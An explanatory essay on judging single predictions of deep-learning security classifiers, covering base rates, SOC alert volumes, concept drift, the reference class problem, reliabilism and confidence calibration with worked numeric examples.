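# Accuracy and trustworthiness in deep learning for security: how an analyst can judge a single prediction

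## How security teams use classifiers and what accuracy measures

Security teams use software to sort files, emails and network events into attacks and harmless activity. Some of this software follows rules that engineers wrote, and some uses machine learning, in which a program works out its own rule from examples that people have labelled. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A program that assigns inputs to categories is called a classifier, and the label it gives one input, such as malicious or benign, is its verdict.

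Developers often summarize a classifier's quality by its accuracy, the share of a set of predictions that are correct. Accuracy describes the whole set, but an analyst, the person on a security team who decides whether something is an attack, has to judge a single verdict on one file or email. For the analyst, a prediction is trustworthy when the available evidence about this input and this model gives good reason to rely on it. An accurate model can still produce many verdicts that don't meet this standard, which is easiest to see when attacks are rare.

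### The security operations centre

Analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or outsourced unit that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to incidents. Endpoint software on laptops and servers, mail filters and network monitors raise an alert when they find something suspicious. Each alert is a short record of what happened, where and when, and a central system collects the alerts into a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work is usually divided. Tier 1 analysts do the first sorting, or triage. Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents and escalate the serious ones, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and do forensic work.

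*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by a security training institute, found that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has two to ten people and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. In the 2026 edition, Crowley reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

Security teams can use a classifier at two points in this flow. They can run it on raw inputs, such as files, to determine whether to raise an alert, or on alerts from other tools to determine which ones a person should see. The same measures apply at both points, though the mix of good and bad inputs can differ greatly.

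### From features to a score, from a score to a verdict

A neural network works on numbers, so the first step is to describe the input as a list of numbers, called features. For a Windows program, these might include its size, the system functions it calls, and how random its bytes look, since compressed or encrypted code looks close to random. For an email, they might include the sender's domain, the links and the wording. Some networks take the raw bytes instead of hand-picked features.

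The network passes these numbers through its layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer combines its inputs into a single number z, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95.

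The weights start out random. During training, developers feed the network files labeled 1 for malicious or 0 for benign. An algorithm measures how far each score is from its label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights reflect whatever patterns separated the two groups in those files, whether or not an expert would consider them signs of an attack.

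The team then picks a threshold, and every input that scores at or above it is labelled "malicious". A file that scores 0.62 is labelled malicious if the threshold is 0.5 and benign if it is 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Where to set it depends on how much a missed attack costs the organisation compared with an hour of an analyst's time, and has little to do with the file.

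### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a classifier scans 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99 of the malicious files and misses one. It wrongly flags 99, or 1%, of the 9,900 benign files and passes the other 9,801. Every standard measure is a ratio of these four counts.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts among all verdicts | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99% |
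| Recall (detection rate) | Malicious files caught, among all malicious files | 99 / 100 = 99% |
| False positive rate | Benign files flagged, among all benign files | 99 / 9,900 = 1% |
| Precision | Malicious files among all flagged files | 99 / 198 = 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.66 |

So a classifier with 99% accuracy, 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate is wrong in half of its alarms, while 9,801 of its 9,802 benign verdicts (99.99%) are correct. The accuracy figure combines both kinds of verdict, so an analyst who applied it to a single verdict would trust an alarm far too much and a benign verdict slightly too little.

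The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the classifier flags, but it is easily mistaken for the share of alarms that are false. Because there are 99 times as many benign files as malicious ones, flagging 1% of the benign files produces as many alarms as detecting 99% of the malicious ones.

When attacks are rare, accuracy can be high even for a program that detects nothing. A program that labels every file benign also gets 9,900 of the 10,000 files right. Its F1 is zero because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the program's recall is zero. F1 also leaves out the benign files that the classifier correctly passes, which is why it is 0.66 here while accuracy is 99%. But F1 is still an average over a set of files, and it does not separate the two kinds of error.

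### Axelsson's base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this point to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate on both sick and healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, which is the share of cases in the population.

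Bayes' theorem gives the general form. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny as well. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. He grouped these into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumed two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its detection rate from 100% to 70% would lower that share only to about 58%. With perfect detection but a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which looks excellent, only about 2% of alarms would be real. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's value more than the ability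 to recognise attacks does.

He called his starting probabilities subjective. He had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he used research on power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Some of the detectors whose published results he reviewed came close to the required rate, and several missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand.

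Later measurement supports the guess about rarity. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. About one alert in 10,000 (0.01%) was connected to a successful attack, the same rate as Axelsson's imaginary disease. If the 99% classifier from the example filtered those alerts, on a day with 24,000 of them it would pass on about 240 false alarms and two or three true ones. The true alarms would not be spread evenly across days, because the centre recorded 11 successful attacks over the period and such attacks come with bursts of alerts (one break-in through a database server set off more than a thousand). On most days, every alarm would probably be false.

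A useful detector is still possible. If the classifier in the file example cut its false positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, it would raise about one false alarm instead of 99, and precision would rise from 50% to 99%. Accuracy would rise only from 99% to 99.98%, so a reader of a results table could easily miss the improvement.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts as benign triggers, where a rule fired as intended but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the behaviour, such as an old system that still needs an outdated version of Java. At least another 27% recorded attacks that failed. Whether a "malicious" verdict on a failed attack counts as correct depends on how someone labelled the data, and that choice affects every measure in the table. Analysts could not have found four of the 11 successful attacks from network alerts alone. Recall computed from a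 set of alerts leaves out such attacks, so it can overstate the share of attacks that the SOC catches.

### Test sets and concept drift

To estimate how a classifier will do on new inputs, developers split their labelled data into a training set and a held-out test set. They train the network on the first and compute accuracy and the other measures on the second. Without the split, a network that had memorised its training files would look perfect.

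The estimate carries over to daily use only if future files resemble the test files or, in statistical terms, come from the same distribution. Malware routinely breaks this assumption because its developers change it on purpose. They can compress or encrypt a program to change its bytes without changing what it does, and polymorphic viruses rewrite their own code as they spread. New families also appear that share few features with the old ones. What a feature indicates can change too. A remote-administration tool that mostly indicated an ordinary IT department last year may indicate an intruder this year if criminals have started using it.

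The general term for this is concept drift, a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to the labels, after a model is trained. Benign software also drifts as vendors release new versions, which increases false alarms.

Axelsson noted an early instance in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, where detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarm rates did not rise correspondingly, and he suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. The detectors matched known signatures rather than using neural networks, so the result applies to deep learning only by analogy.

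Accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. Suppose new malware families reduce recall in the file example from 99% to 70% and nothing else changes. The classifier now misses 30 malicious files instead of one, but its accuracy falls only from 99% to 98.7%. The team might not learn of even this small drop quickly, because someone has to establish the true labels first. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, investigations after an attack took 53 days on average.

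A test set that mixes old and new files at random hides the problem, because the training set then contains files closely related to the test files. Ndichu and colleagues therefore recommend a chronological split for alert filters, such as training on the earlier 70% of the data and testing on the later 30%. They also recommend reporting how performance decays over time.

### More alerts than anyone can examine

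*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs, found no standard benchmark for how many alerts a SOC receives. The reports it collected range from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand. The supercomputing centre receives more, with 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day for a team of nine, although a router handles some of them automatically. The centre is a single site with an unusually open network, but its figures come from logs rather than recollection.

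Recent figures on the share of alerts that nobody examines come from surveys that vendors paid for. Crogl, a company that sells AI for security operations, commissioned one from the Ponemon Institute, which surveyed 649 practitioners in North America. CIO Dive reports that teams in the survey receive an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), seven people handle that load in the average organisation. If all seven did nothing else for eight hours, each alert they investigate would get about two minutes of one person's time.

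Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports a much lower typical volume, a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, though a few very large organisations raise the mean to nearly 1,000. It reports that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* adds that the survey had 250 respondents, who reported their own figures, and that two in five had switched off a detection rule, or considered it, because they could not keep up. Prophet Security also sells AI for this work, and reports of many unread alerts help both companies' sales. The two surveys differ too much on volume for either to serve as a precise estimate. It is easier to believe that a substantial share of alerts goes unread, since this follows from the size of the teams and the time an investigation takes.

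Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming for those marked severe and, as Ndichu and colleagues observe, relying too heavily on their tools' severity scores. As a result, they can miss real attacks. Before the data breach at the American retailer Target, for example, the SOC did not act on alerts that security tools had raised.

An analyst in this position cannot check every verdict and cannot safely accept them all. Suppose the classifier flags a file as malicious with a score of 0.97. From the precision in the worked example, the analyst knows that about half of all such alarms are real, but that figure is the same for this file as for the other 197 in the queue. The analyst still has to decide whether to rely on this particular verdict.

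## Why accuracy does not settle whether to trust one prediction

An analyst who has read that a detector is 99% accurate may reason about the file in front of them like this:

1. The detector was right on 99% of its test cases.
2. This file is a case of the same kind.
3. So the verdict on this file is 99% likely to be right.

The detector's accuracy is not enough to trust its alarm on the flagged file in the worked example, because attacks there are so rare that only half of the alarms are real. People trust most tested instruments because of their past results, as when they take a medicine because it helped other patients, and this usually serves them well.

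The premise about the test results needs only small corrections. If the 10,000 files were a random sample, 9,900 correct verdicts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 98.8% to 99.2% for the detector's long-run accuracy. The interval widens if many of the files are variants of one malware family, because the detector then tends to get them right or wrong together. Wrong labels in the test set can raise or lower the measured accuracy. None of these corrections reduces 99% to 50%, so the problem must be in the claim that this file is "of the same kind" and in the inference from a group to a single case.

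### Which files count as the same kind

Philosophers and statisticians use the term reference class for the group over which someone counts a frequency. Any file belongs to many of them. Suppose the flagged file is packed, meaning that its maker compressed or encrypted the program inside, and that it came from a software supplier whose installers often set off the detector. The team could look up any of these invented counts, which extend the earlier example:

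| Reference class | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scanned files | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Files labelled malicious | 198 | 99 | 50% |
| Packed files labelled malicious | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| This supplier's files labelled malicious | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| This supplier's packed files labelled malicious | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Every row describes a group that contains this file, and choosing between such groups is known as the reference class problem. The analyst can discard the 99% because the 50% takes into account something else they know, that the verdict was "malicious". They have no such reason to prefer 75% to 5%. Some packed files come from other suppliers, and some of this supplier's files are not packed, so neither group contains the other. The group of packed files from this supplier has only three members, and one success in three is compatible with a true rate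 anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates the same difficulty with a man called Sam, whose insurer wants to know his risk of dying within 12 months. The insurer can sort people by age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise and take the death rate among those who match Sam. That rate is useful, but it depends on which traits the insurer chose and leaves out anything else the insurer knows about him. As the insurer adds traits, the rate may never settle, and the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a paper on bare statistical evidence, objects in principle to using a group of one, because it has lost the generality that made the group worth counting.

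Dawid also describes a case in which two groups partly overlap, as packed files and the supplier's files do. A student called Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. His own failure rate across all subjects and the failure rate of all students in statistics are both defensible measures of his risk of failing, but they will usually differ. Medicine has real examples. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews methods that predict a patient's outcome from several risk factors and points out that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks.

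Dawid then takes the opposite route, supposing that a forecaster already has a probability for each case and asking how far observed frequencies can check it. In a town where it rains every second day, one forecaster might always announce a 50% chance of rain, while another announces 100% or 0% and is always right. Both pass the simplest check, that the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The first forecaster fails if the check covers only the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. Dawid extends the check to every group of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Any two forecasters who use the same information and pass this check must eventually give almost the same probabilities.

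This agreement comes close to justifying the idea that a single case has a correct probability. But it holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of cases, including the one at hand, and still pass. The probabilities also depend on the information used. A detector that reads only the file and one that also knows the sender could both pass while giving this file different probabilities. Dawid himself thinks objective individual risks do not exist. People can test a forecaster on many cases and, if the results are good, have limited confidence in its next forecast. He adds that the more detail a forecaster uses, the harder it is to get the forecasts right, which is the problem with the three files in the last row of the table.

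Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that the real problem in judging the probability of a single case is how to choose the objective considerations that should guide the judgment. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed, for medical practice, that such a probability is only a degree of belief and so needs no reference class. Devanesan answers that this does not address the problem. An analyst who says "I'm 80% sure" still had to decide how much weight to give the packing and the supplier.

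The problem is milder for a team that examines many files together. Suppose two detectors disagree about 200 files. One gives them an average 90% chance of being malicious and the other gives them 40%. The team labels all 200 and finds that 120, or 60%, are malicious, so the detectors were off by 30 and 20 points. Because the two averages differ by 50 points, at least one detector would have been off by 25 points or more whatever the team had found, and the team would have known which one to repair. A single file has only one outcome, and if it turns out to be malicious, that is consistent with both a 90% and a 40% forecast.

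### When the inputs change or an attacker picks them

Suppose the team settles on the 75% figure for packed files labelled malicious. That figure comes from past files, and the analyst needs it to hold today. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes trust based on test results as essentially trust in the evaluation. Such trust requires correct labels, test data that resemble future cases, and a metric that measures what users want from the model.

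Concept drift can make the 75% out of date, and the analyst cannot tell this from an individual file because the verdict and published figure look the same as before. Jacovi and colleagues consider inputs from live use the most realistic test data, drift aside, but the team cannot choose which inputs arrive and may not have their true labels.

Attackers can do more damage than drift, because they can choose a file after seeing how the detector behaves. A malware author with a private copy of the detector could make 100 variants of a program, find that the detector catches 99, and send out the one it missed. The detector's recall would be 99% on the variants but zero on what reaches the organisation. The analyst would see a benign verdict from a detector with an excellent record, but the malware author chose the file because it would get that verdict.

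### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Even when the test files represent today's files, accuracy measures only how often the model is wrong. An analyst who can check only some of the verdicts also needs to know which ones are most likely to be wrong.

Suppose detectors A and B each label 1,000 files and get 50 wrong. Both give every verdict a reliability score, meant to show how likely the verdict is to be correct. All of A's errors fall among its 100 lowest-scored verdicts. B's scores are unrelated to its errors, which are spread evenly across all 1,000 verdicts. An analyst reviews the 100 lowest-scored verdicts from each detector and corrects every error among them.

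| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 95% | 95% |
| Errors among the 100 lowest-scored verdicts | 50 | 5 |
| Errors left among the other 900 | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy after review | 100% | 95.5% |

With B, the analyst would have done as well on average by checking 100 verdicts chosen at random, and would have to check all 1,000 files to be sure of finding all 50 errors. A still leaves fewer errors than B when the analyst misses some. An analyst who notices only 80% of the errors among the 100 verdicts they check would leave 10 errors with A and 46 with B.

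Real scores fall between these extremes. A's zero errors in its top 900 verdicts are also a count over a group. They are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 0.3%, and drift can move errors into the high-scored verdicts. A good reliability score therefore gives the analyst a more useful reference class than "all verdicts", because it separates verdicts that are likely to be wrong from the rest, but it does not solve the reference class problem.

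Jacovi and colleagues extend the point to a model with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows users that the model does better on some kinds of input than on others, they can trust it on the kinds where it does better. A detector that was always right about spreadsheets and always wrong about an equal number of scripts would be 50% accurate, but anyone who knew the pattern could use it without making a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct requires access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and a high average accuracy does not reveal those patterns.

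Some evidence from outside security suggests that the most accurate network does not always have the confidence scores that best separate right answers from wrong ones. In *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) gave 2,500 photographs to four image-recognition networks. ResNet-50 was the most accurate, with 75.6% correct, and MobileNet-V2 came second with 68.7%. ResNet-50 was also the most confident in its wrong answers, averaging 0.565 against 0.493 for MobileNet-V2. It was more confident than MobileNet-V2 in its right answers too, but the gap between its average confidence when right and when wrong was slightly smaller (0.32 against 0.35). These are small differences between old networks, and averages are weak evidence of how a network would rank its individual answers.

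Wong and colleagues proposed a trust score that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. ResNet-50 also came first on that score, because being right more often outweighed its extra confidence when wrong. Computing the score requires the true answer to every question, so a team could use it to compare detectors after a test, but not to judge a new verdict.

Accuracy can also mislead a team that is choosing between models. *U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) compares an ideal classifier with two imperfect ones on 400 simulated data sets. One ranked the inputs correctly by risk but gave them the wrong probabilities, while the other gave probabilities that matched the observed frequencies but ranked the inputs incorrectly. The classifier with the matching probabilities had the higher accuracy of the two. Yet when each classifier used the best threshold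 for the decision, the one with the correct ranking did about as well as the ideal classifier, and the other did worse. The paper ranks inputs by their chance of belonging to the positive class, which here would be malware, whereas the ranking that made A useful orders verdicts by their chance of being wrong. A file with a 50% chance of being malicious is in the middle of the first ranking and among the most doubtful in the second.

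### Correct, probably correct, justified and trusted

When analysts call a verdict good, they may mean any of four things. A verdict is correct if the label matches the file. It is probably correct if, given the information in use, most verdicts like it are correct. Believing it is justified if the analyst's evidence about this file and this detector gives good reason to believe it. And the analyst trusts the verdict if they rely on it when an error would cost them something. These can come apart:

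| Case | Correct | Probably correct | Justified | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-tested detector passes a malicious file that uses a new technique. Nothing hints at the attack, and the analyst accepts the verdict. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A detector flags a malicious file. The analyst knows that 95% of such alarms are real but is tired and dismisses it. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Half of a detector's alarms are real. The analyst believes one because the software looks professional, and it happens to be real. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
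| A program labels every file benign. The analyst accepts its verdict on a harmless file because the program is 99% accurate. | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

A team that reviews only the verdicts that turned out badly would criticise the analyst in the first row, who reasoned well, and overlook the analyst in the third, who was lucky.

Jacovi and colleagues call the problem in the third row unwarranted trust. They treat trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the model. A contract is what the user trusts the model to do, and a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by changing how well the model works and seeing whether people's trust changes too. Suppose a manager secretly replaced the detector with a worse one, and the analysts, who had time to see the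 results, kept accepting just as many verdicts. Their trust must have had another cause, such as a polished interface. Their trust in the original detector would be unwarranted even if that detector was excellent, although it would then do no harm.

The idea of a contract also helps explain the mistake in the argument from 99% accuracy. The detector may well meet the contract "right on 99% of files like the test files", but the test results only partly support a different contract, "right about this file". An analyst whose trust rises and falls with the published accuracy has warranted trust in the detector's average performance. If they then trust every verdict equally, they will accept its weakest verdicts as readily as its strongest.

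### Lottery tickets and evidence about one case

The last row of the table is marked "disputed" because philosophers disagree about whether a high frequency can justify a belief about a single case by itself. They often use the example of someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Before the draw, the chance that the ticket will lose is 99.9999%, yet many philosophers deny that the holder knows it will lose. After the draw, the holder reads in a newspaper that another number won. Most people would say that the holder now knows the ticket lost, even if newspapers misprint numbers more often than once in a million.

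So a higher probability cannot explain the difference. A common explanation is that the newspaper report depends on the result. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed its number. The holder's reasoning from the odds would have been the same whether the ticket won or lost.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar distinction for courts in 1986. In one of her cases, a taxi causes an accident at night, and the only evidence about who owns it is that one company runs six of every ten taxis in town. That makes the company more likely than not to be responsible, the usual standard in a civil case. Most people feel that a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that basis, but they would feel differently if a witness had seen the taxi's colour, even though witnesses make mistakes. Thomson called evidence like the witness's report individualised,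 because it has an appropriate causal connection to the fact it supports. The taxi's colour helped to cause the report, but the company's share of the town's taxis has no such connection to this accident.

The program that labels every file benign provides only lottery evidence. 99% of its verdicts are correct, but it would give the same verdict for a malicious file, so an analyst learns nothing from it beyond the base rate. A real detector's verdict depends on the file's contents. In the worked example, a malicious verdict raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 50%, and a benign verdict lowers it to about 0.01%.

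That makes a real detector more like the witness, but how much more depends on which parts of the file affected the score. If the score rose because the program contains code for stealing passwords, the verdict has the kind of connection Thomson asked for. If it rose because the file is packed, the verdict is individualised evidence of packing but only statistical evidence of malice, since legitimate companies pack their software too. Accuracy on a test set doesn't distinguish these cases, because a detector that relies on packing can still reach correct verdicts as long as packing and malice occur together.

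Security teams have good reasons not to demand individualised evidence for every action. A court that relies on market share treats a particular company as a wrongdoer because of a fact unrelated to its conduct. Quarantining a file does not treat anyone as a wrongdoer, and the team can usually release the file later. Suspending an employee's account is closer to the court's situation. An analyst can also act on a verdict without believing it. Isolating a file makes sense at a 50% chance that it is malicious, or even 5%, if a missed attack would do enough damage.

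Some philosophers go further and hold that the ticket holder is justified in believing that the ticket will lose, even without knowing it. On that view, an analyst who knows that 9,801 of the 9,802 files passed by the example detector are harmless could, for that reason, justifiably believe every benign verdict while knowing that one of them is wrong. The analyst can avoid this by not forming the beliefs. The team can leave the files unexamined because the expected cost is low, and record them as "not investigated" instead of "clean". If someone later reports odd behaviour on a computer that received one of those files, whoever checks the record won't think that an analyst has already ruled the file out.

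### The case for relying on a tested record

Defenders of accuracy can accept much of this and still ask what else an analyst could go by. Their position draws support from process reliabilism, a theory of justification developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer hasn't inspected that process. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. After a good cup, the next is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if an unreliable machine made the first one by luck.

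*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this theory to computer simulations, which scientists use to study climates and epidemics. A simulation runs through so many steps that no person could access and check every one that would justify its result. Durán and Formanek call such a process essentially epistemically opaque. If justification required that check, scientists could not be justified in believing their simulations' results. Durán and Formanek instead defend computational reliabilism, which holds that a belief about a simulation's result is justified if the simulation is reliable.

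People then need evidence of reliability that does not come from following the steps. Durán and Formanek give four sources:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they produce the same result. One example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represents individual people.
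- **Past performance.** Earlier successes and failures count for or against the simulation.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

They suggest that much of their account extends to other uses of computers, and most of these sources have a counterpart for malware detectors. A team can test the detector on newer files, compare it with a detector of another design, log which verdicts later investigations confirmed, and consult a malware specialist. Verification is harder to apply. A simulation implements written equations, so engineers can check the code against them. With a neural network, they can check that the software does the arithmetic correctly, but they have no written definition of "malicious" to compare with the weights. Trust in the detector therefore has to depend more on validation, which in practice mostly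 means accuracy on test data.

The philosopher Alex John London similarly argued in 2019 that where causal knowledge is as patchy as it is in medicine, demonstrating that a system is accurate and reliable can matter more than explaining how it reaches its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. Medicine has also adopted treatments because the theory behind them sounded right, and some turned out to be useless or harmful.

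These arguments challenge the idea that trusting a prediction takes more than a tested record. An analyst would have little reason to trust a reliability score, an explanation or a colleague's opinion if it had usually been wrong before. Even the judgment that detector A is better than detector B rests on a count of their errors. On this view, the trustworthiness of a single prediction is accuracy measured on a smaller and better-chosen group of cases.

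That is largely right, but it leaves open how to choose the group. Reliability is a property of types of process, and each verdict is an instance of many types. The verdict on the packed file is an instance of running the detector on any file, on packed files, and on this supplier's files. Epistemologists call this the generality problem for reliabilism, which is the reference class problem applied to a theory of justification.

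Both the broadest and the narrowest types fail. If the relevant type is "running this detector", all of its verdicts are equally justified, including its malicious verdicts on the supplier's files, which are wrong 95% of the time. If the type is so narrow that it covers only this verdict, its reliability is 100% when the verdict is correct and 0% when it isn't, so the verdict is justified exactly when it is correct. Reliabilists need a principled choice in between, and they have proposed several without agreeing on one. One proposal for human beliefs is to use psychology to identify the process a person used. This helps little with a neural network that applies the same operations to every file, because it leads back to the broadest type.

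The defenders themselves add conditions. Under Goldman's principle, a process that is reliable in some situations can be relied on in similar ones, so someone has to judge whether a new situation is similar. In his theory, a person can be justified without having any reason to think the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek instead require researchers to give reasons for relying on a particular verification method, and then to show that those reasons are reliable too. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends, and they offer no way to measure how much reliability each source contributes. London wanted to restrict medical systems to the specific tasks they had been validated for.

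Under these conditions, a detector's 99% accuracy is not a sufficient reason to accept a verdict, even for a reliabilist. The analyst also needs reason to think that this file resembles the files on which that accuracy was measured. The comparison with medicine is weakest here. Lithium's record in clinical trials remains useful because the illness it treats doesn't change in response to those trials, whereas malware authors study detectors and change their malware to evade them.

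The two sides still disagree about cases that the detector's record doesn't adequately cover, such as a new malware family or the class of three packed files. A strict reliabilist would tell the analyst to withhold belief until the team has tested more files of that kind. Someone who accepts Thomson's distinction would tell them to examine the file. If the analyst runs it on an isolated machine and it starts to encrypt every document it can find, they have good reason to call it malicious, whatever the detector's record on packed installers from that supplier. The reliabilist can answer that this inference also depends on a record, because analysts have learned from past experience what such behaviour usually means. But that record is about how programs behave, and the detector's accuracy figure does not include it.

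## Confidence scores, calibration and disagreement between models

The detector gave the file at the front of the analyst's queue a score of 0.97. Most people would read that as a 97% chance that the file is malicious. A neural network's score need not mean that, but developers can measure how far off the score is and correct part of the difference. They can also train several networks and check whether the networks agree about the file.

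### The softmax output

A network that sorts inputs into several categories produces one number for each category, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into scores by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The score for category k is

e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K)).

Suppose a network's logits for one file are 2 for ransomware, 0 for spyware and −1 for benign. Softmax raises e to each logit, which gives 7.39, 1 and 0.37, then divides each result by their total to get scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The category with the highest score becomes the verdict, and that score is its confidence. With only two categories, softmax is the same as the logistic function applied to the difference between the logits. A malware detector with a single score s and a threshold of 0.5 therefore has confidence s in a "malicious" verdict and 1 − s in a "benign"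 one.

These scores are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula ensures this for any logits, even those of an untrained network with random weights. If all three logits were three times as large, the verdict would still be ransomware, but its confidence would rise from 0.84 to more than 0.99. Scaling the logits this way changes a model's confidence but not its accuracy, which depends only on which logit is largest.

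Any link between scores and frequencies has to come from training. Developers usually train a network to minimise the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(s), where s is the score of the correct category. The loss is 0.22 when the correct category scores 0.80 and 0.01 when it scores 0.99, but a confident mistake that leaves it with 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. With unlimited data, the network with the lowest average loss would be one whose scores equal the true frequencies. Real training sets are limited, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that a large network can learn to classify nearly every training example correctly, after which training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. By then the network makes almost no confident mistakes on the training set that would push its scores back down, but it will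 make more of them on new files.

Softmax also makes the scores for the model's categories add up to 1, even for a file unlike anything in the training set. Such a file can still get a high score for one category.

### Calibration and its error measure

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

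where Ŷ is the verdict, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence. Few verdicts share exactly the same confidence, so developers group test predictions with similar confidence into bins. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions, all scored 0.95, and 80 of them are correct. The gap is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 80 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 71% to 87%.

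The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of that bin's predictions that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. If the test set has 900 other predictions in a second bin, with an average confidence of 0.99 and 98% of them correct, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.024. The ECE is small even though one prediction in ten is in the first bin, where confidence and accuracy differ by 0.15. For high-risk uses, developers can instead report the largest such gap in any bin.

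Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 50 predictions scored 0.92, of which 49 are correct, and 50 scored 0.98, of which 46 are correct. The average confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy is 95%, so the gap is zero, although each half is off by 0.06. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Kumar and colleagues showing that binning tends to make ECE understate miscalibration. The paper therefore also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is calculated without bins.

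A low calibration error does not make a detector useful. If 1% of files are malicious, a program that assigns every file a 1% probability of being malicious is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish malicious files from benign ones.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, often works best. It has five steps:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
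2. Run it on a validation set, labelled examples that it did not train on, and keep the logits.
3. Divide every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, and compute the scores from the results.
4. Find the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the validation set.
5. Use that T for every new input.

A T above 1 moves the scores towards an even split between the categories, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. In a two-category detector, a T of about 2.1 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.80, which is the correction needed for the overconfident bin. It also turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.60 into 0.55. The largest logit remains the largest, so no verdict changes if the threshold is 0.5. A team that uses a threshold of 0.9 would have to lower it to 0.74 to keep the same verdicts.

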